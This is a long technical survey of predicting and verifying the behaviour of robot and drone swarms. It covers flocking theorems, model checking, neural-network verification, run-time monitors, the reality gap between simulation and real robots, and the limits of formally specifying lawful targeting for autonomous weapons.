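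In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) found that a small obstacle can reverse the direction of a large simulated flock, an effect that a small test would miss. The flock had about two million Vicsek-type particles, and the obstacle was a disc 22 radii wide. Occasionally, a dense clump formed behind the disc and moved against the flow. It gathered more particles and grew into a band that swept through the whole flock, usually reversing the flock's direction. In a system 16 times larger, with a somewhat larger disc, the flock almost never returned to steady, uniform motion.

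No drone swarm is anywhere near this size. When Codina and colleagues reduced the noise enough, even a very dense clump placed in the flock by hand could not reverse it. *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter* (2026) also stresses that one obstacle destroys order only in flocks that are already close to disorder. *Local interactions in active matter are reinforced by spatial structure* (2024) found that many obstacles shift the boundaries between kinds of group behaviour and add a further kind. Operators who want predictable flocking should therefore stay well away from the threshold between order and disorder, and need to know where it lies for their terrain and number of drones.

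### Maps of what a swarm will do

Vega and colleagues simulated robots that all follow one simple turning rule, using many combinations of settings, and mapped the group behaviour that each combination produced. They want charts for swarms similar to those a chemist uses to look up whether water will be ice or steam at a given temperature and pressure.

They then tested part of the map on real ground robots with a 12-degree field of view. According to the map, a well-shaped rotating circle needed nine robots, and in trials with four to eleven robots, that was the number at which one formed. The map also predicts that the circle will become too large and break up at 31 robots, but this remains untested because the researchers had only eleven.

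Vega and colleagues also proved that a group of *N* robots can keep moving in a perfect circle if each robot's angle of view is exactly 360°/*N* and it can turn tightly enough. The circle's radius is then the range of view divided by 2 sin(180°/*N*). Twelve robots with a range of 2 metres and a 30-degree view would hold a circle with a radius of about 3.9 metres. If one robot fails, the remaining eleven would need a view of about 32.7 degrees, so the proof no longer applies to them. They may well keep circling, but the evidence for that comes from simulations, in which groups often circle without an exact match.

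The proof shows that a group already in a circle will stay in one, but not that a group will form one. In simulations that began from other arrangements, groups with suitable settings often formed the circle, but a few with settings near the edge of the permitted range eventually fell apart. The maps are also incomplete, because each varies only two of the robots' five adjustable settings. They also omit two of the six known behaviours, a pulsing circle and one that keeps collapsing, which arise only from very particular starting positions. An inspector who relied on the maps would not know that the swarm could do either.

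### Is emergence in the swarm or in the observer?

Vega and Nowzari ask readers to imagine six objects moving steadily around a circle. The paths would be identical whether the objects were parts of one rigid wheel, separate objects carried along by outside forces, robots reacting to what they see, or robots programmed to make a circle. Vega and Nowzari conclude that whether observers call the circle emergent, and what type of emergence they see, depends on what they know or believe about its cause.

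Some researchers disagree, and hold that a group property is emergent if it is new compared with the properties of the parts, whatever anyone knows about it. In one account, emergence depends on how much of a system an observer looks at and in how much detail, but not on what the observer knows. Vega and Nowzari also quote the complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson, who objects that if emergence means surprise, it becomes "a measure of our ignorance" and shrinks as understanding grows. They partly accept this objection and propose classifying emergence relative to a stated body of knowledge.

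The mathematics partly supports both camps. Before Cucker and Smale's theorem, people watched for alignment in simulations, and the theorem let them calculate it for the same flock. With Rule 110, however, even someone who knows the rule and the entire starting row has no general way to predict its behavior over unlimited time. For a commander, the label matters less than which facts about the group someone can establish before launch, and under what conditions.

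### Learned controllers

The same difficulties apply to learned controllers. A small neural network can reproduce Rule 110's eight cases, so training can produce rules that, like Rule 110, have no general shortcut for predicting their behavior. Learned flocks can also have thresholds in noise and density. Engineers can likewise map these thresholds by simulation, without interpreting the network.

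A theorem's guarantee applies to a learned controller only if the controller meets the theorem's conditions. Continelli's theorem requires the influence curve to be positive, bounded and continuous, and to fade slowly enough, however the curve was chosen. Engineers could therefore let training set the curve and build the software so that the curve never falls below, say, 0.1/(1 + *r*). Every controller that training could produce would then align, as long as the assumptions about delay and contact held, but training could change very little besides the curve.

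Most learned flocking controllers have more freedom. The network of Zhu and colleagues turns sensor readings directly into a force, and the table of Brambati and colleagues mixes alignment with attraction, so the theorem applies to neither. It doesn't apply to Reynolds's hand-written rules either, because they include separation and cohesion. Whether a proof applies depends on the form of the controller, and even a short list of written rules may not have the required form.

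A high training score doesn't prove that a swarm is stable, because it reflects only the starting conditions that came up in training. To prove stability from every starting condition in some range, engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system moves. Choi and colleagues use one that combines the largest speed relative to the flock's average motion with a term for how far the flock has spread. For a neural controller, engineers can train a second network to produce a candidate function. They then have to use a computer search, related to model checking, to show that the function never rises anywhere in the range. That search gets harder with every drone added, and a result for three drones doesn't automatically hold for twenty. Continelli's proof, by contrast, holds for a flock of any size.

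## Formal verification of swarms and of neural networks

The flocking theorems apply only to controllers of a particular form. In model checking, a computer searches every possible state of a system for any that break a stated requirement. This works for almost any set of rules, as long as the number of states is finite and small enough to search.

### A toy swarm

Suppose two drones patrol a strip of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and take turns moving one cell. If the drones are in adjacent cells, the one whose turn it is moves away from the other. Otherwise, a drone in an end cell moves inwards, and a drone in any other cell keeps moving in the same direction.

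A state fully describes this system at one moment by giving each drone's cell and heading, and whose turn it is. Each drone has 5 × 2 = 10 combinations of cell and heading, so there are at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 states. Engineers write requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. "G" means "always" and "F" means "eventually", so "no drone ever leaves the area" becomes G(A is inside and B is inside).

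A single drone always meets this requirement, but two drones can break it. If A is in cell 3 heading left and B is in cell 1, A flies on to cell 2. B now has a neighbour in the next cell, so it moves directly away and leaves the strip. A model checker would print these two moves as a counterexample, a sequence of states that breaks the requirement.

Giving the boundary priority over the neighbour doesn't solve the problem, because B would then move inwards and hit A. If a drone in an end cell waits whenever the other is next to it, two drones that start in separate cells can never leave or collide. But this proof covers only two drones. With three, a drone can have a neighbour on each side, and the rules don't specify what it should do then.

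### Two robots pass and three fail

In 2012, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked the "alpha algorithm", a controller that engineers had already run on real robots, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, the robot turns round. When it regains contact, it turns in a random direction so that the group doesn't bunch together.

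The requirement, written GF(connected), was that any robot that loses contact must eventually reconnect. In the model, each robot had four possible headings on a small grid whose edges wrap round.

The requirement held for two robots moving at the same time on every grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, but it failed for three. In one counterexample, two robots travel north, one directly ahead of the other, while the third starts out heading south. The third loses contact, turns round and follows them at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two are still in contact with each other, so neither reacts. Increasing the radio range or the threshold didn't help.

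Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failures in a separate simulation, and the algorithm's inventor already knew of the flaw. A counterexample from a simplified model is useful evidence because engineers can replay it in a more realistic setting. A proof is harder to transfer to that setting because it depends on every simplification in the model.

Timing is one of those simplifications. When the robots moved one at a time, even two of them failed. Dixon and colleagues judged one-at-a-time movement unrealistic, because real robots check their connections several times during each movement and so react almost together. In *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) instead left simultaneous movement out of their model of the same algorithm, because it would let two robots swap cells by passing through each other.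 An inspector who reads that a swarm is "verified" therefore needs to ask which model of time the engineers used.

### How the search grows

Each added robot multiplies the number of joint states, which engineers call state explosion. On the 8 × 8 grid, two robots have about 262,000 joint states and three have about 134 million. Checks with two robots moving together took less than a second, but some with three took more than an hour.

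Antuña and colleagues reduced the number of states the computer has to search by describing every position relative to one reference robot. If the whole group shifts two cells east, the description stays the same. For three robots on a 6 × 6 grid, this cut one check from almost ten hours to seven minutes. It also raised the largest grid they could check from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16. The method relies on all places being alike, as they are on a grid that wraps around. A fixed boundary makes some places different, so checking that the robots stay inside an area would lose much of the saving.

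If the machines are identical, it may be enough to count how many are in each state, which reduces the work far more. Suppose each of twenty machines is always in one of five states. Together they have 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, joint states, and a computer that examined a million per second would need about three years. There are only 10,626 ways to divide twenty identical machines among five states, and the same computer could examine them in about a hundredth of a second. However, the counts don't show which machine is where. They might show that three drones are returning to base, but not whether two of them are about to collide.

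In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled a swarm by counting how many robots were searching for food, grabbing it, carrying it to the nest, returning empty-handed or resting. This let them check swarms of 100 to 500 robots with PRISM, a model checker that handles probabilities. They could not have checked even tens of robots represented one by one. They confirmed, for example, that the energy of a swarm starting with 2 million units would never fall below 1.9 million before the time limit.

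The model simplifies chance as well as the robots' positions. If 100 robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the model moves exactly ten of them to the grabbing state. In a real swarm, the number might be four or seventeen. The check therefore covers the swarm's average behaviour under many settings, and an unlucky swarm could still run short of energy. The model also leaves out the time that robots spend avoiding one another. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming* (Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, 2016) applies probabilistic model checking to flying vehicles that follow an algorithm based on ants' foraging.

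### Proofs for any number of machines

A commander who launches twenty drones may have seventeen an hour later, so a proof for exactly twenty is of limited use. Ideally, one proof would cover every size of swarm. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no general method can determine, for every system, whether a property holds at all sizes.

The reason is similar to the one for Rule 110. A row of simple machines can together act as a computer, with each machine storing one symbol of its memory. A row of *n* machines can run any program that needs at most *n* symbols. For a given program, the requirement that no machine ever signals "the program has stopped" holds for every number of machines exactly when the program never stops. A method that could always check this requirement for every size would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible.

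Verification can still give an answer for particular swarms. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, model one or a few robots exactly and, for the rest, record only which states contain at least one robot, but not how many. If the requirement holds in this reduced model, it holds for every larger swarm. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the reduced model also allows some behaviour that no real swarm could produce.

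In that case, their program looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more can't change the answer. For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, the cutoff was three. Since three robots can fail to stay connected, so can any larger number. This settled a question that Dixon and colleagues had left open, whether extra robots might repair the connections. Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking the three-robot swarm took 15 seconds. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and a direct check of seven ran out of time.

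The proof assumes identical robots on a fixed grid, where more than one robot can occupy a cell. It shows that some possible run leaves a robot lost forever, but not how likely such a run is. For other swarms, the search for a cutoff may never end.

In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano avoid that problem by setting a time limit. One of their example requirements is that a robot has at least a 90% chance of joining the swarm within ten steps. Their method always determines whether such a requirement holds for all sufficiently large swarms and, if it does, gives a size that is large enough.

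The method works because, in a large enough swarm, it can treat every possible action as taken by at least one robot. If each robot has a 10% chance of sending a certain signal at a given step, the probability that at least one robot sends it is about 88% in a group of twenty and 99.997% in a group of a hundred. But the robots in this model respond only to which actions others take, not to how many others take them. A rule such as "turn back if fewer than three neighbours are in range" would need a different description.

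### Smooth movement and real robots

Drones move continuously rather than jumping between cells. A hybrid model represents this by combining a controller's separate states with quantities that change smoothly, such as position. A program then computes every value that these quantities could reach.

In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), Schupp, Leofante and colleagues modelled robots that synchronise their flashes, as some fireflies do. Each robot's clock rises steadily from 0 to 1. At 1, the robot flashes and resets its clock, and every other robot multiplies its own clock by a fixed factor, for example 1.3. If one clock reads 0.8 and another 0.5, the first robot flashes 0.2 seconds later, and the second clock jumps from 0.7 to 0.91.

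When each clock had an exact starting value, the program showed that up to 280 robots would synchronise. But exact values allow only one possible run, so this result is not much stronger than a careful simulation. When each starting value could lie anywhere in a range of 1% to 3% of the full cycle, the program could prove synchronisation for two robots but not for three within a minute. If the ranges allow different robots to flash first, the program has to follow every possible order. Operators never know a drone's starting position and speed exactly, so results for ranges matter more to them.

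Other engineers combine several kinds of evidence. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied the task of fetching items in a public cloakroom, using five robots in a test arena 3.7 metres square. The robots wander at random until they find a carrier, a small platform that they lift from below. One requirement was that no robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit.

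They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, built models from the results, and checked the models with PRISM. They also ran five trials with real robots, tracked by external cameras. Every method showed that the swarm broke the requirement. In 200-second trials, a robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds in the detailed simulator and 73 seconds in the real arena. The detailed simulation therefore revealed the fault but underestimated its size, which is an example of the reality gap.

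The agreement is not fully independent, because PRISM searched models built from averaged simulation data, not the robots' own code. It therefore could not reveal behaviour that the simulations had missed. The fault was also fairly predictable, since the robots wandered at random and had no information about where the exit was. The team suggests placing a radio beacon at the exit, changing the robots to avoid it, and repeating the checks.

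### AERoS

An inspector also needs to know which requirements to check and how the evidence fits together. International standards cover the safety of individual robots, but not hazards that arise from a group. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process with six stages to fill this gap:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the whole swarm.
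2. Turn these into measurable requirements for emergent behaviour, and have experts and simulations check them.
3. Specify the data needed for design and testing, including what each robot can sense and share.
4. Develop the emergent behaviour.
5. Verify it.
6. Deploy it.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument. Together these form a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use and place.

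The cloakroom requirements show how specific the second stage can be. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area at any time. A robot must travel at less than 0.25 m/s within three metres of a visitor. If communication fails completely in 10% of the swarm, any rise in encounters with people must stay below 10%. One trained person should monitor between 5 and 20 robots.

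AERoS adapts a process for assuring machine learning, with emergence replacing learning as the main source of complexity. Much of it would therefore suit a swarm with learned controllers equally well. It helps engineers organise evidence but doesn't make any individual proof easier.

### How to check a neural network

A neural network usually takes continuous inputs, so even a small network has more possible inputs than a computer could test one by one. A verifier instead works out what the network could do across a whole range of inputs.

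Suppose a tiny network sets a drone's speed from *x*, the distance in metres to its nearest neighbour. It has two neurons of the most common kind, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. The first outputs max(0, 5 − *x*), the second outputs max(0, *x* − 3), and the speed in metres per second is their sum. The speed must never drop below 1 m/s when *x* is between 2 and 6.

Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 3 over that range. Adding the two minimums guarantees only that the speed is at least 0, which is not enough to prove the requirement. A verifier can instead split the range at 4. The first neuron outputs at least 1 between 2 and 4, and the second outputs at least 1 between 4 and 6. The requirement therefore holds for every distance in the range, including those nobody tested.

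Large networks are hard to verify because they can require so many splits. Each neuron of this kind either outputs zero or is active, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, although most can't occur or don't matter.

Reluplex, a verification method that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early success. They tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had trained 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. It proved that the networks tested never advise "clear of conflict" in a specified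 region where another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It also found counterexamples to other requirements.

Verifiers have since become far faster. By 2025, leading ones such as α,β-CROWN used graphics processors to compute bounds and try splits in parallel, and could check some image networks with millions of weights. They usually check that a network's label for a given picture stays the same if every pixel changes by at most a small amount. This can show that slight noise won't make the network label one particular picture of a rock as a boat, but not that it will label the next rock correctly, because nobody can state in terms of pixels what all rocks look like.

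### From one network to many

A proof about one piece of advice doesn't show that the whole flight is safe. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran checked what happens when an aircraft repeatedly follows the advice of the ACAS Xu prototype networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an instant response to each piece of advice, and another aircraft flying in a straight line. Even so, they found starting positions that led to collisions. In the toy swarm too, each move follows a reasonable rule, but the sequence of moves breaks the requirement.

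Checking several networks together is even harder. Twenty drones, each with a 128-neuron network, have 2,560 neurons in total. A check over ten steps must include every network ten times, or 25,600 neurons, as well as the drones' movements. Shortcuts for checking a single network do not remove this growth.

The methods for swarms of any size can help if the learned part is limited. Kouvaros, Elena Botoeva and Cosmo De Bonis-Campbell showed this in 2024 for identical agents that each use a neural network to perceive their surroundings and hand-written rules to choose actions. Their method reduces questions about any number of such agents over a limited time to questions about a small number of agents. They tested it on a social game much simpler than twenty drones flying in wind, but the agents' design is like that of the rescue drone searching for boats.

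### Replacing or overruling the network

Engineers who can't verify a network may be able to verify a simpler copy of it. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that turns a trained network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the neighbour closer than five metres?", that ends in an action. VIPER first trains a tree to imitate the network. It then lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation, and trains a new tree on the larger set of examples. For a toy version of the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that provably never loses.

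The proof covers only the decision tree distilled from the network, so the drone has to run the tree. The resulting controller is learned and can be checked, and if the tree is small, it is also a minimal-cognition controller. Distillation may fail when no small tree performs as well as the network. It also does not address the problem of interaction between drones.

A run-time monitor lets the network control the drone but overrides it when an action would be unsafe. Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of its area at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and takes half a second to react. It travels 5 metres before it starts braking and another 10 metres before it stops. A monitor that takes over at least 15 metres from the edge will therefore keep the drone inside, whatever the network outputs. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher (2018) point out in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* that engineers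 then need to verify only the monitor. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) includes a tool that generates monitors from formal descriptions and has been tried on an autonomous rover.

The guarantee depends on the proof's physical assumptions. A strong tailwind lengthens the stopping distance, and a 20-metre error in the drone's position estimate is larger than the whole margin. Monitors can also conflict. One that keeps drones apart might push a drone towards the edge while another holds it back, as in the toy swarm. Engineers then need to verify the monitors together.

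### Comparing the two families

The table sets out what each method has achieved in the examples above.

| Method | What it established | Number of machines | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, robot by robot | Whether lost robots always reconnect | 2 or 3 | Small grid, fixed pattern of timing |
| Counting robots in each state | Limits on the swarm's total energy | 100 to 500 | Identical robots, average behaviour, no positions |
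| Finding a cutoff | That robots can stay lost forever | Every number above 2 | Identical robots, fixed grid, shared cells allowed |
| Hybrid model | That clocks synchronise | 280 from exact starts, 2 from ranges | Every robot detects every flash at once |
| Network verifier | That certain advice never occurs | 1 | Stated range of inputs, one decision at a time |
| Run-time monitor | That a drone stays inside an area | Each drone separately | Correct position, known braking and wind |

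For a single drone, hand-written rules are clearly easier to verify than a neural network. An inspector can check everything that a controller with sixteen states can do. Verifiers can also prove useful facts about a network of a few hundred neurons, but each proof covers only one requirement and one range of inputs. The advantage of hand-written rules shrinks if the controller takes continuous-valued sensor readings, because it then has as many possible inputs as the network.

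For verifying a swarm, a controller's size matters more than whether it was learned or written by hand. Counting and cutoffs work best with identical machines that have few states. Brambati and colleagues' learned 20-row table could suit these methods better than a long hand-written program. Engineers mostly can't apply them to large neural networks without first dividing the networks' inputs into a few categories. Small controllers therefore keep some of their advantage in a swarm, but the proofs achieved so far involve few robots or leave out positions, collisions or chance. None comes close to predicting where twenty drones will be in wind and traffic.

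Farrell and colleagues add that both counting and symmetry assume the machines behave alike. A swarm of identical drones no longer meets this assumption if one drone loses a motor or a radio.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

All these methods check a system against a stated requirement. For an autonomous weapon, the most important requirement would be that it attacks only lawful targets, but nobody has formally specified that. A formal specification must use terms that a machine can evaluate, such as a position or a time. Whether a building is a military objective depends on how people are using it and what its destruction would achieve at that moment. Proportionality is no easier to formalise, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit.

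This objection applies equally to both families. A dozen readable rules that use the label "military vehicle" capture the legal category no better than a network that produces the label. A correctly labeled vehicle might still be carrying wounded soldiers. Better verifiers wouldn't help, because the requirement they would need to check is missing.

Limits on area, time and number, by contrast, are easy to specify. "No drone ever leaves the box" is G(inside), and "every drone has landed after 30 minutes" is G(if the time is past 30 minutes, the drone is on the ground). Fire exits also involve legal and moral questions, but the cloakroom team could specify a fire exit as a rectangle on the floor that no robot may enter.

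Limits on area and time also avoid much of the state explosion. If each drone's monitor can enforce them regardless of what its neighbours do, a proof for one drone covers every drone of the same design, and therefore the whole swarm. A limit on number, such as "no more than three drones circle the same object", is harder because the drones must agree on which object is which and which drones are already there, and a lost message could bring a fourth. An operator can avoid this by giving each drone a fixed allowance before launch, but this makes the swarm somewhat less flexible.

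A monitor can enforce such limits on any controller, so they give little reason to prefer simple rules over networks. They also restrict where and when harm can happen, but don't determine who is harmed. If a fishing boat drifts into the box ten minutes after launch, the swarm can attack it even while every drone satisfies its proven limits. Someone therefore has to keep track of what is in the area until the drones have landed.

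## Experiments with robots: transfer from simulation, faults and interference

Proofs and simulations describe idealised robots, but real robots snag on walls, differ slightly from one another and measure distances badly. A swarm therefore usually performs worse than its designers expected, a shortfall known as the reality gap. A group in Brussels has measured this gap under the same conditions for controllers built from simple modules and for neural networks. Its work is the closest so far to a direct comparison of the two kinds of controller.

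### Modules against networks

Mauro Birattari's group at the Université libre de Bruxelles works with e-pucks, two-wheeled robots seven centimetres across. They can sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and other robots within about 70 centimetres. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) introduced a program that assembles controllers for e-pucks from twelve ready-made modules. Six are behaviours, such as "explore", "stop" and "move towards neighbours", and six are conditions for changing behaviour, such as "the floor is black". The program links up to four behaviours into a finite-state machine, tries many versions in simulation and keeps the one that scores best at the task.

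People can read the resulting controllers. *AutoMoDe-Chocolate* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which a robot moves towards its neighbours until the floor under it is black, and then stops. Once stopped, it has a one-in-four chance of setting off again every tenth of a second, and it always sets off if the floor is grey. A reader can guess that these robots will collect on black patches.

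The rival program, EvoStick, evolves a neural network for the same robot. The network has 24 inputs, two outputs that set the wheel speeds, and no layers in between, so evolution adjusts only 50 numbers. Both programs use the same simulator and the same number of simulated runs.

The modular controllers did better on both of the original tasks, gathering in one place and foraging. To test whether this was only because their program used a better search method, Francesca and colleagues used the same method to produce neural networks. These networks never did better than EvoStick's, which rules out the search method as the cause.

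The 2015 work was a larger and stricter test. Five researchers who did not know which methods would compete each invented a task for 20 robots. One task was to gather in a shelter with a single open side, and another was to spread out into a connected network over as much floor as possible. The researchers also competed as designers and had four hours for each task, which someone else had invented. They could write any code for one task but had to use the twelve modules for another.

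Across the five tasks, the modular program beat both EvoStick and the people who wrote code without restrictions. People who had to use the modules beat the modular program, but an improved version of the program, Chocolate, then beat those people. Francesca and colleagues had expected the modules to hold the human designers back, and wrote that the results "proved us wrong".

EvoStick beat the original modular program in one task, the covering network, where the modular program's controllers performed much worse on the real robots than in simulation. The task depends on measuring the distance to neighbours, which e-pucks do poorly. Simple modules can't prevent the losses caused by a sensor that works worse than the simulation assumes, and even Chocolate's score fell noticeably.

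### How far the scores fell

EvoStick is a basic method, so it may have been a weak baseline. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested it alongside eight more advanced ways of evolving networks. The nine methods each produced ten networks for each of five missions, 450 in total, and 20 e-pucks ran them in a walled arena of about five square metres. The study also included Chocolate and a random-walk controller for comparison.

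In simulation, all nine kinds of network did clearly better than random wandering, and some matched or beat Chocolate. On the real robots, all nine scored significantly below Chocolate and only slightly above random wandering. The advanced methods had no useful advantage over EvoStick.

The robots' movements suggest why the real swarm behaved differently from the simulated one. Real robots got stuck on walls and each other and formed clusters, whereas simulated robots slipped past. Real robots also differ slightly from one another, and some drove in squashed, irregular loops instead of the neat circles seen in simulation. Both problems were worse where robots crowded together, so small errors in the model of one robot led to larger errors in predicting the group's behaviour.

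In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) found that Chocolate's scores on two missions fell by an average of 29% between simulation and reality, and EvoStick's by 81%. To check whether a poor simulation was to blame, they designed new controllers in a different simulation model. The scores fell by almost the same amounts, 25% for Chocolate and 86% for EvoStick.

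They also measured how well a swarm's score in simulation predicts its real score, which is close to measuring predictability at the level of the group. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, covering 45 missions. For each controller, they calculated the error by dividing the difference between the predicted and real scores by the real score, then squaring the result. If a simulated swarm fetches 60 objects and the real one fetches 10, the error is (50/10)², or 25.

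| Origin of the controller | Share of the 1,021 | Median error | Typical gap between forecast and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved neural network | 49% | almost 26 | about five times the real score |
| Program using modules | 38% | 0.1 | about 32% of the real score |
| Human designer | 13% | 0.08 | about 28% of the real score |

This is strong evidence in favour of modules for anyone who has to make decisions from a simulation. A commander could plan around a forecast that is wrong by a third, but not one that is wrong by a factor of six. However, a score is a coarse measure, because two swarms that each fetch ten objects could take very different paths and get in the way of different people.

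Simulation was much less reliable for choosing between controllers. When Ligot and Birattari compared pairs of controllers from the same study, the simulation used for the design identified the better one only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Testing each pair in a simulation model that had not been used for the design raised this to 54%. It also cut the median error for evolved networks from almost 26 down to 1. Engineers can run this check before any robot moves, and a controller whose score drops sharply in the new model will probably also do badly in reality.

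### Why restriction helped

Birattari's group explains the results by the trade-off between bias and variance, an idea from statistics. A flexible model can fit quirks of its training data that won't appear in new data, so its results vary with the data it was trained on (variance). A restricted model misses some real patterns (bias) but depends less on the quirks. For a robot controller, the simulator is the training data. An evolved network can rely on the way simulated robots slip along a wall. This is less of a risk with the modules, because every module that moves the robot has obstacle avoidance built in. Random wandering, which nobody had tuned to the simulator, worked about equally well in simulation and on real robots.

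These experiments support limiting what a controller can do, whoever or whatever designs it. They don't quite show that hand-written rules are better than learned ones. Chocolate's controllers are partly learned, because a program chose and tuned them in simulation. The code that people wrote freely was entirely hand-written, but it crossed the reality gap less well than the code they built from modules. EvoStick's networks are also very small, with 50 weights and no memory.

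The modules also contain a lot of human knowledge. Their designers knew the e-puck and the kinds of task that researchers usually give it, so a task that needed a module beyond these twelve might have produced a different winner. The neural networks used for comparison have also stayed small. *Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots*, which adds communication between robots, uses a network with 90 weights and no hidden layer. *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, which adds artificial scent trails, uses one with 427 weights. Both are extensions of EvoStick. The group's results are therefore little evidence about the larger networks that now fly drones, which are trained by other methods.

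### How little a robot needs

Engineers have also tested how much a swarm can do with almost no sensing or computing. In 2014, Melvin Gauci, Roderich Groß and colleagues made e-puck robots gather using a single sensor on each robot that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. The robots have no memory and do no arithmetic. A robot turns on the spot if it detects another robot and reverses along a curve if it doesn't. In 30 trials with 40 real robots, an average of 98.6% of the robots ended up in one cluster.

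Gauci and colleagues proved that two robots with this controller always meet within a time they could calculate. For larger groups, they relied on simulations of up to 1,000 robots. They also proved that if the sensor's range is too short, no controller of this kind can guarantee gathering. The rule fits in one sentence, but it isn't hand-written in the usual sense, because a computer found the four wheel speeds by systematically searching the possible combinations. Francesca and colleagues remark that such work blurs the line between manual and automatic design.

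Flying robots need more than one bit of information, but sometimes only a little more. In 2019, in an experiment that de Croon and colleagues describe in their review, Kimberly McGuire and colleagues sent 33-gram drones into an office building without a map or an outside positioning system. Each drone set off in its own preferred direction, followed walls around obstacles, and used radio to avoid the others. To return, it followed the rising signal strength of a radio beacon. In one test, six drones explored about 80% of the open rooms. Someone who knows these rules can predict that the drones will spread out and then try to come home, but not which rooms they will miss.

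Gábor Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew a flock of 30 drones outdoors in 2018 with no central controller. The drones used satellite positioning and exchanged their positions and velocities by radio. They followed rules that resemble Reynolds's but also account for delays, limited acceleration and walls. People could still read each rule, but the rules had eleven adjustable settings, too many to tune well by hand, so the team used an evolutionary program to find values that made the rules work together. The flock stayed together and avoided obstacles.

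### Learned controllers in flight

Learned controllers have transferred from simulation to real robots much better in recent drone experiments than evolved networks did on e-pucks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a network that flew six drones with no communication between them (*Back to Newton's Laws*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*). The network runs on a $21 computer and receives a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in view, of only 16 by 12 pixels. Unlike a minimal-cognition controller, it has a memory that carries information from one image to the next.

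Zhang and colleagues' simulator consists of equations that a computer can differentiate. After each simulated flight, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would have altered the outcome and adjusts the weights accordingly, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses only the score of each attempt. On one drone-flying task, this method needed about a tenth as many simulated samples as a standard method. The crude simulation treated a drone as a single point with measured air drag and control delay, and the obstacles were boxes, balls, cylinders and flat surfaces.

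In one test, three drones on each side of a gate had to swap sides, and the gate was too narrow for all six at once. Some drones waited, some followed others through, and some backed away to let oncoming drones pass, until all six got through. This cooperation was emergent, because the training score covered only speed, distance from obstacles and smoothness of flight. An inspector who read the scoring formula could not have been sure that the drones would give way rather than all wait forever. A motion-capture system supplied each drone's velocity and the direction of its goal, so the drones did not rely on their own sensors alone.

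One of the team's side experiments supports the explanation from Brussels. A version of the network with a much finer depth image, 128 by 96 points, did better in training but worse in testing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the finer image let the network fit details specific to the training world. Restricting a network's input may therefore help a learned controller work outside its training world, much as modules help a finite-state machine.

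Other learned controllers from 2026 transferred surprisingly well to real drones, though the tests were often small. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, five drones followed a leader through dense obstacles without exchanging messages. A controller in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* was trained on a simulated 0.7 kg drone and then flew a real one weighing more than 7 kg. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, a drone trained only among stationary obstacles completed all ten real flights past an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. It succeeded in only 64 of 100 simulated trials among dense moving obstacles, so the flights past one slow obstacle greatly overstate how well it handles moving obstacles in general.

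In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a drone continue learning while it flew. Its top speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds. At constant braking, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the drone would have needed about 13 times the distance to stop. A safety margin that an inspector worked out before take-off would then be too small, unless it allowed for the highest speed the drone could learn to reach.

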